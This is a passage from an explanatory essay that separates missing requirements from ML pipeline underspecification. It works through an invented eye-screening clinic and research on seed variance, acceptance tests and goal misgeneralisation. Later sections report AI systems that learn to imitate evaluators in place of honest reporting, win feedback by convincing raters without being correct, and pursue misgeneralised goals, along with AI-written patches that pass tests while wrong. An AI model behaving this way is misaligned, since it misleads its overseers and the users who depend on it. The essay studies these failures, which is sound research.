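The study also covered models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. The researchers varied the seed and the type of unit in the network. The resulting models differed in how much they used a patient's physiology and how much they used signs of hospital routine, such as the time of day when staff took a measurement. Models that had looked equally good could therefore perform differently at a hospital with a different routine.

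The genetic experiment used polygenic risk scores, which add up the small effects of many genetic variants, rather than a neural network. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so several variants can carry nearly the same information, just as u and v did on the vendor's clean lenses. D'Amour and colleagues grouped related variants into clusters and built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by choosing one variant from each cluster at random. The scores performed similarly on held-out people from the training population, but their performance varied more in other populations, where people inherit the variants in different combinations.

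These results are from 2020, and developers have since replaced most of the models involved. The results established that the problem occurs in very different kinds of pipeline, from linear scores to the largest image networks of the time.

### When every predictor has the same defect

A model can also fail in use because the wrong behaviour scored best on its training data. Suppose the vendor's lenses had been dusty too, and its specialists had counted the specks as bleeds when they labelled the photographs. The labels would then equal v, while u would often be smaller. Only (0, 1) would get a perfect score, so every successful training run would return it. At the clinic, it would report three bleeds in a healthy eye.

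This is a structural mismatch, which D'Amour and colleagues treat as a separate kind of failure that earlier researchers had studied under names such as "shortcut learning". In a structural mismatch, the behaviour that scores best on held-out data conflicts with the behaviour that people need. Pipeline underspecification doesn't require such a conflict, because a good predictor may score as well as the bad ones. For example, the vendor with clean lenses could have shipped (1, 0) without losing any accuracy.

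Retraining several times helps distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch. If all the predictors do equally badly on a stress test, a structural mismatch is the more likely explanation. If some do well and others badly, the pipeline does not determine how its predictors behave on that test.

Many real failures look like a mixture. On pixelated pictures, the average ResNet-50 copy lost 56 percentage points of accuracy, and a copy one standard deviation above the average still lost about 54. The seed accounts for only a small part of the fall, so a buyer who retrained ResNet-50 and kept the best copy would gain very little. This doesn't prove a structural mismatch, because a predictor that stays accurate on pixelated pictures might exist elsewhere in F*, where a change of seed would be unlikely to reach it.

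### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

Statisticians knew long before 2020 that many models can fit the same data. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define a Rashomon set as the models of a given class whose training loss or risk lies below a threshold. They call the Rashomon effect almost synonymous with underspecification, except that it leaves open how the models behave on data from elsewhere. A Rashomon set may also include models that no training run would reach, whereas F* contains only those the pipeline could return.

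Predictive multiplicity means that models which fit the data equally well make conflicting predictions for the same inputs. This can happen without a deployment shift. If two models each diagnose 95% of patients correctly but make their mistakes on different people, they disagree about 10% of patients. The clinic's overall error rate is the same with either model, but the choice may matter a great deal to an individual patient.

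Such conflicts are common. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19% of the test pictures. Jordan then gave both networks the same seed but multiplied one starting number in one of them by 1.001. After a long training run, they disagreed on 5.14% of the pictures, so this tiny change had almost the same effect as a new seed.

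Models can also agree on an answer for different reasons. Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the seed. The networks performed similarly, but standard methods for explaining their decisions often gave inconsistent or contradictory results. A bank might therefore give a rejected applicant different advice after retraining its model, even if the new model were no more accurate. Ley and colleagues call their 1,000 networks a sample of the "underspecification set", which is narrower than F* because only the seed varies. Averaging several networks made the explanations more consistent.

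### Measuring the degree of underspecification

Teney and colleagues wanted to measure how underspecified a task is. Their example is a collection of pictures in which cars always appear in cities and birds in nature. A model can label these pictures correctly by looking at either the object or the background, and nothing in the data shows that the object is what counts. For a dataset and a class of models H, they define the degree of underspecification as

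vol(H′) / vol(H)

The volume of a set is roughly how much of the space of possible parameter values it takes up. H′ is the largest subset of H in which every model has low risk on the training and validation data, and any two models give different predictions on nearly all data from outside the training distribution. A ratio near zero means that few parameter settings fit the data and disagree with each other outside the training distribution.

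The last condition is too strict for the yes-or-no tasks the definition focuses on. If one model labels a picture "yes" and another labels it "no", a third must match one of them, so three models cannot all disagree with each other on nearly every picture. H′ can therefore contain at most two different patterns of answers, however many ways there are to fit the data.

Teney and colleagues estimate the degree of underspecification by counting how many different models they can train. For each model they compute the input gradient, which measures how the output responds to a small change in each pixel. A penalty pushes the gradients of different models toward right angles with each other, so that the models rely on different features. That penalty alone would allow a huge number of meaningless models that respond to isolated pixels, so a second penalty keeps the gradients close to variations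 that occur in natural images.

They applied the method to software that answers questions about pictures. Three models gave the same answer when asked whether the man to the right of a hammer was wearing glasses, but relied on different parts of the picture. The method thus finds members of F* that changing the seed might miss. But the number it finds depends on how heavily the researchers weight the penalties, so the method is more reliable for detecting underspecification than for comparing its degree between tasks.

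### Is the variation only noise?

Any test set is finite, so some variation between seeds is luck. To measure how much, Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 with different seeds. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 percentage points, which is more than the differences developers compete over. But when Jordan split the test pictures into two halves, the quarter of runs that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points.

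If a network's mistakes on different pictures are independent of each other, the standard deviation of its score between runs should be

√(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n

where n is the number of test pictures and pᵢ is the share of runs that get picture i wrong. The formula gives 0.145 points for these networks, and the observed figure was 0.149. Jordan used the small excess to estimate how much the networks would differ on an unlimited supply of pictures from the same source. The answer was a standard deviation of 0.033 points. A developer who retrains this network in search of a lucky seed is therefore wasting computing time.

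This supports the objection for data from the training distribution, but the result was different for other data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their accuracy really differed, excluding differences due to the chance selection of test examples. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on a collection of sketches. Accuracy on ordinary pictures accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on each of the shifted sets. The networks were thus practically equal on the training distribution and measurably different elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues' account predicts this pattern, though Jordan did not know what caused it.

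The differences are still small. Jordan expects some pair among 50 such networks to differ by more than one point on sketches, a gap few buyers would notice. The variation on pixelated pictures in the 2020 study was much larger, too large to be due to chance. ImageNet's held-out set contains 50,000 pictures, so if the networks' mistakes were independent, the standard deviation would be at most 0.22 points. Across the 50 ResNet copies, it was 2.4 points.

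The medical test sets were far smaller, so chance was a more plausible explanation for the variation in the models' scores. D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests to assess this. In these tests, researchers shuffle the records of which photograph came from which camera, so that the "new camera" group becomes a random mixture of the same size. They measure how much the models' scores vary on that group and repeat the shuffle many times. If scores vary more on the real group than on nearly all the shuffled ones, the group's size cannot be the reason. The evidence against chance was stronger for the retinal models' variation on the unseen camera than for the skin models' variation between skin types.

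More recent work has found that certified robustness varies far more than accuracy. A network is certifiably robust on an input if someone can prove that no sufficiently small change to that input will alter the answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points in certified robustness across 10 seeds, with 83 points between the best and the worst. An earlier study by David Picard found a standard deviation of 0.1 points in the ImageNet accuracy of 50 networks, with 0.5 points between the best and the worst.

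Chance in the choice of test pictures seems unlikely to explain most of the differences in robustness between seeds. In the 2026 study, the correlation between seeds' robustness on two sets of test data was 96.3% in one case and 45.5% in another, whereas Jordan had found almost no such correlation for accuracy. Where the correlation is as low as 45.5%, the seed that is most robust on one test set may not be the most robust on the next, so a developer can't always rely on one test set to choose a seed. The result counts as pipeline underspecification only if the 10 networks score about equally on an ordinary held-out test.

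### Can a held-out score predict performance after a shift?

If held-out scores reliably predicted scores after a shift, the members of F* would also perform alike after the shift, and underspecification would matter much less. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found many cases where held-out scores did predict shifted scores. They trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and plotted each one's accuracy on shifted data against its held-out accuracy, using scales stretched near 0% and 100%. The points often lay almost exactly on a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected set of similar pictures, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. For 162 models that classified satellite images, tested on later years and on the region where they did worst, it accounted for 98.4%.

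The models usually did worse on the shifted data, but by a predictable amount. This is compatible with Jordan's finding that held-out accuracy was useless for choosing between seeds, because Miller and colleagues compared good models with poor ones, while Jordan compared models that were practically equal, with almost no difference to base a prediction on.

Miller and colleagues offer a theory of when the line should appear. They consider inputs with many dimensions, a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary, and a shift that moves the data in a random direction. Because the direction is independent of the classifier, the shift has little effect on any one classifier, and departures from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. An adversary who knew the classifiers could choose a direction that broke the line. The line could also break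 by chance, if the shift happened to affect the feature on which equally good predictors differ, as the dust did at the clinic.

They also found exceptions in practice. In Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue samples, the shifted data came from a hospital outside the training set that stained and photographed its samples differently. Models that were 95% accurate on held-out samples from the original hospitals scored between about 50%, no better than chance, and 95% on samples from the new one. The variation persisted when the researchers averaged each model type's results over 10 training runs, so random seeds alone did not cause it.

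Later researchers have questioned how reassuring the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy is. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that the popular benchmarks contain no shifts in which relying on a misleading correlation hurts the model's accuracy. A linear relationship found on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence of how models will perform in deployments where such shifts occur.

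Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a search method called OODSelect to find coherent subsets of shifted test sets where models with higher held-out accuracy did worse. Some of these subsets made up more than half of a test set. Because OODSelect searches for bad subsets, the ones it finds are bound to be worse than a random sample. But the patients at a clinic that buys a model are not a random sample either, and could resemble one of those subsets.

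A buyer with no labelled data might look at disagreement between models instead. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) found that when networks' accuracy on shifted data is linearly related to their accuracy on the original data, the rates at which pairs of networks agree on the two datasets are linearly related too. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so the paper could use it to estimate accuracy on unlabelled shifted data. The clinic could run several of the vendor's models on its own photographs before paying a specialist to label any.

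*ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of methods for making such estimates, found that the methods fail when the data fall into groups defined by a strong misleading correlation. Without such a correlation, the agreement method ranked performance fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.68 and 0.92 across seven categories of picture. In the dust example, comparing (1, 0) with (0, 1) would reveal the problem, because they give different answers for every photograph from the clinic. But if the vendor's specialists had counted dust as bleeds, all the models would give the same wrong answer.

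## Can either problem occur without the other?

Either problem can occur alone. A vendor can retrain its model many times and get the same behaviour each time, even though nobody has decided whether that behaviour is acceptable. A clinic can state exactly what it needs and still receive a model that falls short because of an unlucky random seed.

### Four versions of the clinic's purchase

Suppose that the vendor trains ten copies of its eye-screening model, changing only the random seed. All ten find about 94% of the diseased eyes in the vendor's held-out photographs, and the vendor will deliver one of them. (These figures, and those in the rest of the example, are invented.)

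With luck and good preparation, neither problem arises. The contract requires the model to detect at least 90% of diseased eyes in readable pictures from the clinic's camera, and to prompt for a new photograph when a picture is unreadable. The vendor trained on thousands of pictures from that type of camera. All ten copies detect between 92% and 94% of the diseased eyes at the clinic and prompt for new photographs in the same cases, so the clinic has no reason to prefer one copy over another.

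Now suppose that only requirements are missing, because the contract again has none for unreadable pictures. All ten copies classify a nearly black picture as healthy, and an eleventh would too, but the contract doesn't specify whether they should have asked for another photograph.

Researchers can deliberately make a task's instructions less complete without changing the agent's training pipeline. *LHAW* (2026) describes doing this for long AI agent tasks by removing information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context, categories that the researchers drew from failures on 33 tasks. Agents that weren't told what output was expected produced work that was correct on some reading but didn't fully meet the user's needs, and agents that lacked context made systematically wrong assumptions.

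In a purchase where only the pipeline is underspecified, the contract names the clinic's camera and the 90% threshold, but the vendor has no training pictures from that camera. At the clinic, six of the copies find 93% of the diseased eyes and four find 81%. Everybody agrees that 81% is a breach, but the vendor can't tell from the held-out scores which copies would fall below 90%. The epidemic forecaster similarly knew exactly what to predict but couldn't choose between two pairs of values that matched the early counts.

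Both problems can also occur together. Suppose the contract requires the model to "work for all patients", and the ten copies find between 78% and 93% of diseased eyes in patients over 80. Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. If the parties agree that the model must find at least 90% in every age group, they can tell which copies fail, but the pipeline will still produce copies that fail. If the vendor combines the ten copies into a single model that finds 86%, the clinic's results no longer depend on the seed, but nobody has decided whether 86% is enough.

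In that last purchase, the vendor could collect the photographs on which its copies disagree and ask the clinic what the right answer would be for each. Some of the photographs may show situations that neither party had thought about.

### The same cases as sets

Let S be the set of predictors that meet the requirements. (Jackson and Zave's formula uses the same letter for a specification.) When requirements are missing, S is undefined, but usually only in part. The clinic's contract clearly excludes a model that calls every patient healthy, but it may not determine whether S includes a model that calls black pictures healthy. If the clinic has an unwritten requirement in mind, S could be either the set the clinic intends or the set the contract describes. If two clauses conflict, S is defined but contains nothing the vendor can build until somebody decides which clause to relax.

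Pipeline underspecification is a property of the near-equivalent set F*, whose members behave differently outside the training distribution. Once S is defined, the effect depends on how the two sets overlap:

- If F* ⊆ S, every predictor the pipeline could return is acceptable, and the differences do no harm.
- If F* ∩ S = ∅, every predictor fails, and a different seed won't help. A structural mismatch has this effect.
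- If F* has some members inside S and some outside, the result depends on which one the vendor happens to ship. When six copies in ten meet the contract, a vendor that picks one at random has a 40% chance of breaching it.

The set F* depends on the pipeline and its data, while the set S depends on what people have agreed. A researcher can therefore show that predictors differ without knowing S, as Ley and colleagues did with explanations of financial decisions. But the researcher must know S to judge whether those differences are harmful.

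Either problem can logically occur without the other, but in practice they often have a common cause. For example, a vendor that has never heard of the clinic's camera won't write a requirement for it or collect photographs from it.

| | Missing requirements | Pipeline underspecification |
|---|---|---|
| What is missing | A decision about which behaviour is acceptable, or a record of it | Data or a selection rule that would separate good predictors from bad ones |
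| What it belongs to | An agreement between people | A training procedure and its data |
| Evidence that reveals it | People judge the same output differently, and no written requirement settles it | Retrained models with equal held-out scores behave differently on a stress test |
| Who can fix it | The clinic and the vendor, with specialists and patients | The vendor's engineers, often with data from the clinic |
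| How | Ask, decide, and write down the behaviour and its threshold | Add relevant data, change the training objective, or reject predictors that fail a stress test |

Following a framework from safety engineering, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly has separate research areas for specifying the desired behaviour, designing a system that meets the specification, and verifying that the system meets it.

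### Is pipeline underspecification just a missing criterion?

D'Amour and colleagues give the best argument for treating the two problems as one. They point out that developers can, by definition, resolve underspecification by adding criteria for choosing among the predictors in F*. D'Amour and Heller describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements practitioners have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. If F* contains both good and bad predictors, something must distinguish them, and only the good ones would remain if someone had stated that difference and built it into the pipeline. On this view, the pipeline lacks a requirement, just as the contract lacked one about unreadable pictures.

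Much of this is right. Suppose that c(f) measures how well predictor f meets a requirement, such as the share of diseased eyes it finds on the clinic's camera, and t is the threshold. Adding the criterion reduces F* to

{f in F* : c(f) ≥ t}

If c measures everything the requirements cover, and does so without error, this set is F* ∩ S.

This is also why no general-purpose criterion will work. Shape is the right feature for telling cars from birds, but Teney and colleagues note that it can be sensible to favour colour or texture when recognising traffic signs or outlining parts of medical images. Colour also distinguished blood from dust in the retinal photographs. Someone who knows the task has to say which features matter, so fixing pipeline underspecification usually depends on stating a requirement.

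But writing a requirement down doesn't make it a criterion in this sense. The contract already stated the 90% requirement for the clinic's camera, and signing it did not make F* any smaller. To reject the bad copies, the vendor has to calculate c(f), which requires correctly labelled photographs from that camera.

The clinic also has to supply enough photographs to test the copies reliably. Suppose it supplies 300, of which 30 show a diseased eye, and the vendor keeps any copy that detects at least 27 of those 30. A copy that detects 81% of diseased eyes in the long run would pass about 15% of the time, and one that detects 93% would fail about as often.

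Teney and colleagues ran an experiment in which the training data could not show what a developer wanted. They made collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. During training, all four matched the label, so a model could rely on any of them. Standard training produced a model that relied only on the handwritten digit. It scored about 99% on a test where that digit determined the answer, and about 50%, no better than guessing, on tests of the other three pictures. A developer could have clearly required the model to tell coats from pullovers, but writing that requirement down would not have changed the model.

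The researchers then trained eight models with the penalties that push models to rely on different features. After further training, the best model on each test came within two percentage points of one trained on data from that test. However, they used the test results to choose the best model, so although the new pipeline could produce a model that recognised coats, identifying it still required labelled collages.

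A small sample may be enough for this. For tumour detection at an unfamiliar hospital, Teney and colleagues set aside 1% of the hospital's test images, fewer than 1,000. Models' accuracy on this sample had a 99.87% correlation with their accuracy on the hospital's test data.

For other requirements, developers may be unable to get the labels at all. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, study how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about facts that its developers can't observe. They define the requirement exactly. If Y is the fact in question, the answer y is honest when, for every possible alternative ŷ,

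Pr(Y = y | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | what the system observes)

The probabilities are the system's own, so an honest answer is its best guess.

One example is a system that learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the system could learn either to report whether the code is correct or to report what the engineer would conclude. Both policies get a perfect score in training, but they give different answers about code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to find.

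Friedl and colleagues prove that training may return the policy that imitates the evaluator, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training. The result applies when the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training and the training method does not favor some systems over others when they all perform optimally on the training distributions. Adding "be honest" to the requirements would not help, because the feedback can depend only on what the evaluator can observe.

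The theorem shows that dishonesty is possible but not that it is likely. A training method might favour honesty for other reasons, or researchers might find a way to base feedback on the system's internal workings. Another of their theorems covers the case where the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict. Every system that performs optimally then imitates the evaluator, so the mismatch is structural.

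A defender of the reduction could use a broader definition of "specification", such as the one in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), which includes the training environment, the reward function and the training algorithm. Then anything a pipeline leaves undecided is a gap in the specification. This is reasonable for a designer who controls the whole process, but it doesn't settle whether the clinic or the vendor has to act. It also doesn't turn missing requirements into a pipeline problem. When all ten copies classified the black picture as healthy, the pipeline had left nothing undecided about that picture, but the clinic and the vendor still had no requirement for it.

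### When correct feedback produces the wrong goal

Engineers can build a requirement into a system's training rewards without determining what the system will do elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) studies models that received correct feedback in training and remained competent in a new setting, but behaved there as if they had a different goal.

In one experiment, an agent in a simulated world had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. During training, a partner program sometimes visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The rewards depended only on the agent's own visits. When the researchers replaced the partner with one that took a wrong order, the agent kept following and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, although it could observe its penalties.

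Shah and colleagues explain goal misgeneralisation much as D'Amour and colleagues explain underspecification failures. In both accounts, training can return any of several equally good predictors, and which one it returns depends partly on chance and partly on inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to favour some solutions over others. Goal misgeneralisation is the narrower idea, because the model must still pursue something competently. When Shah and colleagues turned an agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which they don't count as goal misgeneralisation.

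A written instruction may not be enough either. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns. The instructions were to give the value once all the variables were known. Given 6 + 2, Gopher responded with a question about the value of 6. The instruction covered this case, but all the examples also fit a rule of always asking a question first.

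More varied experience can solve the problem without changing the requirement. In a simple game, an agent earned points for collecting apples, lost points when monsters hit it, and could pick up shields to protect itself. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting too many shields in longer games after the monsters had gone. Agents trained on 100-step games behaved almost the same as agents trained on the full 200 steps. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce this problem, and acknowledge that these are little evidence of how common it is.

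Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, prove when a wrong goal can survive training. Imagine a mouse that learns to find cheese in mazes, where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. In a share α of the training mazes, it is somewhere else. If the total reward in any maze is between 0 and 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses nothing in the usual mazes and at most 1 in the others. Its average loss is therefore at most α. If training accepts any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best, it can return this mouse whenever

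α ≤ ε

For example, the cheese might be elsewhere in 1% of the mazes while training tolerates a loss of 2%.

They propose training for the worst case instead of the average. A policy's regret in a maze is the best possible reward there minus the reward the policy gets. An adversary looks for mazes where regret is high, and the mouse trains on those. The best policy has zero regret in every maze, so a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the best policy's loses at most ε on average over any mixture of the mazes. A mouse that ignores the cheese no longer meets this standard if it loses more than ε in reward by doing so in some maze.

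Both methods have the same requirement, "find the cheese", and differ only in procedure. In experiments, existing versions of the worst-case method were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than standard training, but they didn't always prevent it completely. The proof assumes that developers can train on the unusual mazes and that the rewards there are right. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare situations. If nobody has decided what should happen in those situations, the worst-case method will need requirements that don't exist yet.

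### Wishes, blueprint and behaviour

Shah and colleagues relate these failures to three kinds of specification that Ortega, Maini and colleagues distinguished in 2018. The ideal specification is what the designers want. The design specification is the objective they use to build the system. The revealed specification is the objective that best describes what the system does.

A gap between wishes and blueprint can lead to specification gaming, in which a system scores well by doing something its designers didn't want. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. A gap between blueprint and behaviour can lead to goal misgeneralisation. In the report's example, an agent learned to collect a coin from one location and still went there after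 researchers moved the coin.

Pipeline underspecification fits the gap between blueprint and behaviour, because one blueprint allows several behaviours. Missing requirements fit the scheme less neatly. The people who wanted correct answers knew what they wanted, but their feedback rewarded something else. If nobody at the clinic has thought about unreadable pictures, however, the ideal specification is itself incomplete, and there is no wish about those pictures for the blueprint to misrepresent.

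Writers use "underspecification" when discussing both goal misgeneralisation and goal misspecification. Shah and colleagues call the feedback behind goal misgeneralisation "underspecified", whereas *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) names under-specification as a frequent cause of goal misspecification, the failure to express the intended goal in the training objective. It adds that misspecification and misgeneralisation can affect the same system.

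The blueprint can be hard to identify when people provide the feedback. Suppose the vendor's specialists labelled only pictures from clean lenses, and the model counts dust as bleeding. If the specialists would have made the same mistake with dusty pictures, the fault could lie in the blueprint. If they would have labelled those pictures correctly, it could lie in how the model generalised. The model is the same either way, because nobody showed the specialists a dusty picture during training.

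The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* avoids the difficulty by asking whether a failure was caused mainly by incorrect rewards during training or by the model's inductive biases. This is easier to investigate, but the records may still not give an answer. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery shop although its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Perhaps training included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. But the developers had told raters to put helpfulness first, so the raters may have rewarded such advice. One of the developers guessed that the ratings on harmful questions were inconsistent. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) also finds that the two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart in particular cases.

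Alex Turner objects to a plan that often accompanies the scheme. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem*, a 2023 summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes the plan as expressing what people want in a loss function, training an AI on it, and getting the AI to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step involves an unnecessary difficulty or assumption. Even if Turner is right, the clinic still needs its contract, because a buyer must be able to judge a model's answers whether or not the vendor's loss function expresses the same standard.

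## Why does a written requirement not settle the acceptance test?

Suppose the clinic and the vendor have closed every gap in their contract. It covers unreadable photographs, the clinic's camera and patients of every age, and both sides agree on what each clause means. The clinic still has to find out whether the model it receives meets those clauses. A held-out test isn't enough to establish this, because a model can pass the test without meeting them.

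### When is an acceptance test sound?

An acceptance test is sound if every predictor that could pass it meets the requirements. S is again the set of predictors that meet the requirements. Let A be the set of predictors that the vendor's pipeline could return and that would pass the test. The test is sound if

A ⊆ S

Suppose the clinic's held-out test has a pass mark of 90%, and the members of F* all score about 94%. They all pass, so F* ⊆ A. If even one of these predictors misses too much disease on the clinic's camera, it is in A but not in S, and the test is unsound. Better wording in the contract can't change this, because A depends only on the pipeline and the test.

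A larger held-out test can't separate the good predictors in F* from the bad ones either. More photographs make it less likely that a bad model passes by luck, but even an unlimited supply from the vendor's cameras would only give each predictor's exact risk on the training distribution, which is practically the same for every member of F*. Raising the pass mark to 95% would reject all of them, including the good ones.

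Tests of conventional software can be unsound too. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examines code patches that AI tools wrote for SWE-bench and that passed the projects' tests. A tool called PatchDiff searched for inputs on which a patch and the developers' own repair behaved differently. A difference isn't always a fault, because the program may never have to handle that input, so the researchers inspected a sample by hand. They estimated that 11.0% of the passing patches were wrong, and that this inflated the tools' success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average. The estimate assumes that wrong patches are spread evenly among those PatchDiff flagged. Some faulty patches passed because the tests never ran the code that contained the mistake.

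Software testers accept this risk partly because they assume that a programmer who understands the task writes a nearly correct program, and that most of the remaining faults are small slips. They call this assumption the competent programmer hypothesis. If it holds, a set of tests that catches small slips is very useful.

Nobody can assume the same of a trained model. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, point out that learning involves chance and that the finished system's behaviour depends mainly on data rather than instructions. An optimiser doesn't have an understanding of the task that would keep it close to the right answer on unfamiliar photographs. The program that counted every dark spot as a bleed made no mistakes on photographs taken with the vendor's clean lenses, but it got every photograph from the clinic's dusty lens wrong.

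### A hundred copies of one model

Suppose the vendor trains 100 copies of its model, changing only the random seed, and all of them pass the held-out test. (The figures are invented.) The contract requires the model to find at least 90% of diseased eyes on the clinic's camera. There, 60 of the copies find 93% and the other 40 find 80%. The vendor delivers one at random. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it meets the requirement, given that it passed, is

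P(meets | passes) = P(passes | meets) × P(meets) / P(passes) = 1 × 0.6 / 1 = 0.6

The clinic would have been 60% confident without the test, so the pass has told it nothing about its camera.

Now the clinic adds a stress test in which the model must detect at least 180 of 200 diseased eyes photographed with the clinic's own camera. If the photographs are independent, a copy with 93% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes it finds) detects 186 on average and passes about 96% of the time. A copy with 80% sensitivity detects 160 on average and passes about once in 10,000 attempts. Almost any copy that passes therefore meets the requirement, and the clinic wrongly rejects only about 4% of the good ones.

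The test works this well because the good and bad copies are far apart. If the 40 bad copies found 88% of diseased eyes instead, each would pass about 23% of the time. The clinic's confidence in a copy that passed would then be

0.6 × 0.96 / (0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.23) ≈ 0.86

Requiring 184 detections would cut the share of bad copies that pass to about 5%, but it would also reject about a quarter of the good ones. The clinic needs more photographs to reduce both errors.

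Even a perfect camera test settles only the camera requirement. Suppose the contract contains five requirements that the held-out test doesn't check. Each is met by 60% of the copies, and whether a copy meets one has no bearing on whether it meets another. The share that meets all five is

0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

A copy that passes the camera test still has only about a 13% chance of meeting the other four requirements. If the same 60 copies met all five, one test would be enough, but there is little reason to expect that, because scores on different stress tests were only weakly related in D'Amour and colleagues' image networks.

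### High-scoring models that broke known rules

Some requirements are obvious before anyone collects data. A traffic light can't be red and green at the same time, and it can't move. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) contains 243 rules like these, written in formal logic, for 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each. The models tested draw boxes around the things in each frame. For each box, a model gives each of 41 labels a number between 0 and 1, and a label applies if its number is above a threshold.

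*Machine Learning with Requirements*, by Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, also reports these results and argues for putting requirements at the start of development. Whatever the threshold, at least 89% of the predictions from six leading designs violated at least one rule. One model labelled a traffic light red and, one frame later, labelled the same light both red and green. The violations came partly from the training data, where some labels also broke the rules, for example by describing a vehicle as both incoming and outgoing.

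The same paper reports an experiment on the risk of diabetes. A person's chance of developing diabetes within seven years can't be lower than their chance within six. Giunchiglia and colleagues used data on people aged 40 or over with no history of diabetes from UK Biobank, a large British health study. They trained a separate model for each period from one to ten years, using four methods. With logistic regression and random forests, about 20% of people received at least one prediction that fell as the period grew longer. With neural networks and XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, over 99% did.

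Neither experiment demonstrates pipeline underspecification, because neither compared how often retrained copies broke the rules. The figures also count violations without measuring how serious they are, so a predicted risk that slips from 1.20% to 1.19% counts as much as one that halves. The experiments do show that a rule can be common knowledge and still have no effect on a model if nobody builds it into the training or checks the results against it. Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model follows such a rule. The random forests had the lowest score for five-year predictions and the fewest violations, so a buyer who chose by score would have passed over the most consistent method.

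### A buyer accepts one model

The clinic could object that it will use one fixed predictor, not 100. If that predictor does well enough on the clinic's own camera, it hardly matters that another copy would have failed.

This is right if the test measures the required behaviour directly, in the conditions of use, and on enough cases. In the version of the example where bad copies find 80% of diseased eyes, the clinic can ignore the other copies. Even if only 10 of the 100 copies were good, one that detected 180 of the 200 diseased eyes would have more than a 99% chance of meeting the requirement.

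When the test is less decisive, how much a pass tells the clinic depends on how many of the other copies are good. Suppose again that bad copies find 88%. A pass then justifies 86% confidence that the copy is good if 60 of the 100 copies are good, but only about 32% if 10 are. To interpret the same test result, the clinic therefore needs some idea of how often the pipeline produces good models. Retraining is one way to find out.

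The objection also depends on the model not changing. Delseny and colleagues limit their analysis to models that finish learning before they go into service, which are the easiest to test. A model that kept learning at the clinic could become a different predictor from the one that passed the test.

### Missing conditions and rare failures

A direct test isn't always possible. The clinic may replace its camera in two years with one that nobody has built yet, so no vendor can supply photographs from it. When real data are scarce, the National Academies committee recommends that the Air Force invest in software that generates synthetic examples. A test on synthetic photographs relies on a new domain assumption, that they resemble the real ones in whatever ways affect the model's output. If the simulator's designers didn't think to include dust, the test won't catch a model that counts dust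 as blood.

Rare failures are a problem even when data exist. Suppose a model fails on each use with probability p, and a tester runs n independent trials without seeing a failure. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

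p ≈ 3/n

If a model makes no mistakes in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A model that makes no mistakes on 300 photographs could still have an error rate of 1%. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and the tester then needs about 47,000 trials.

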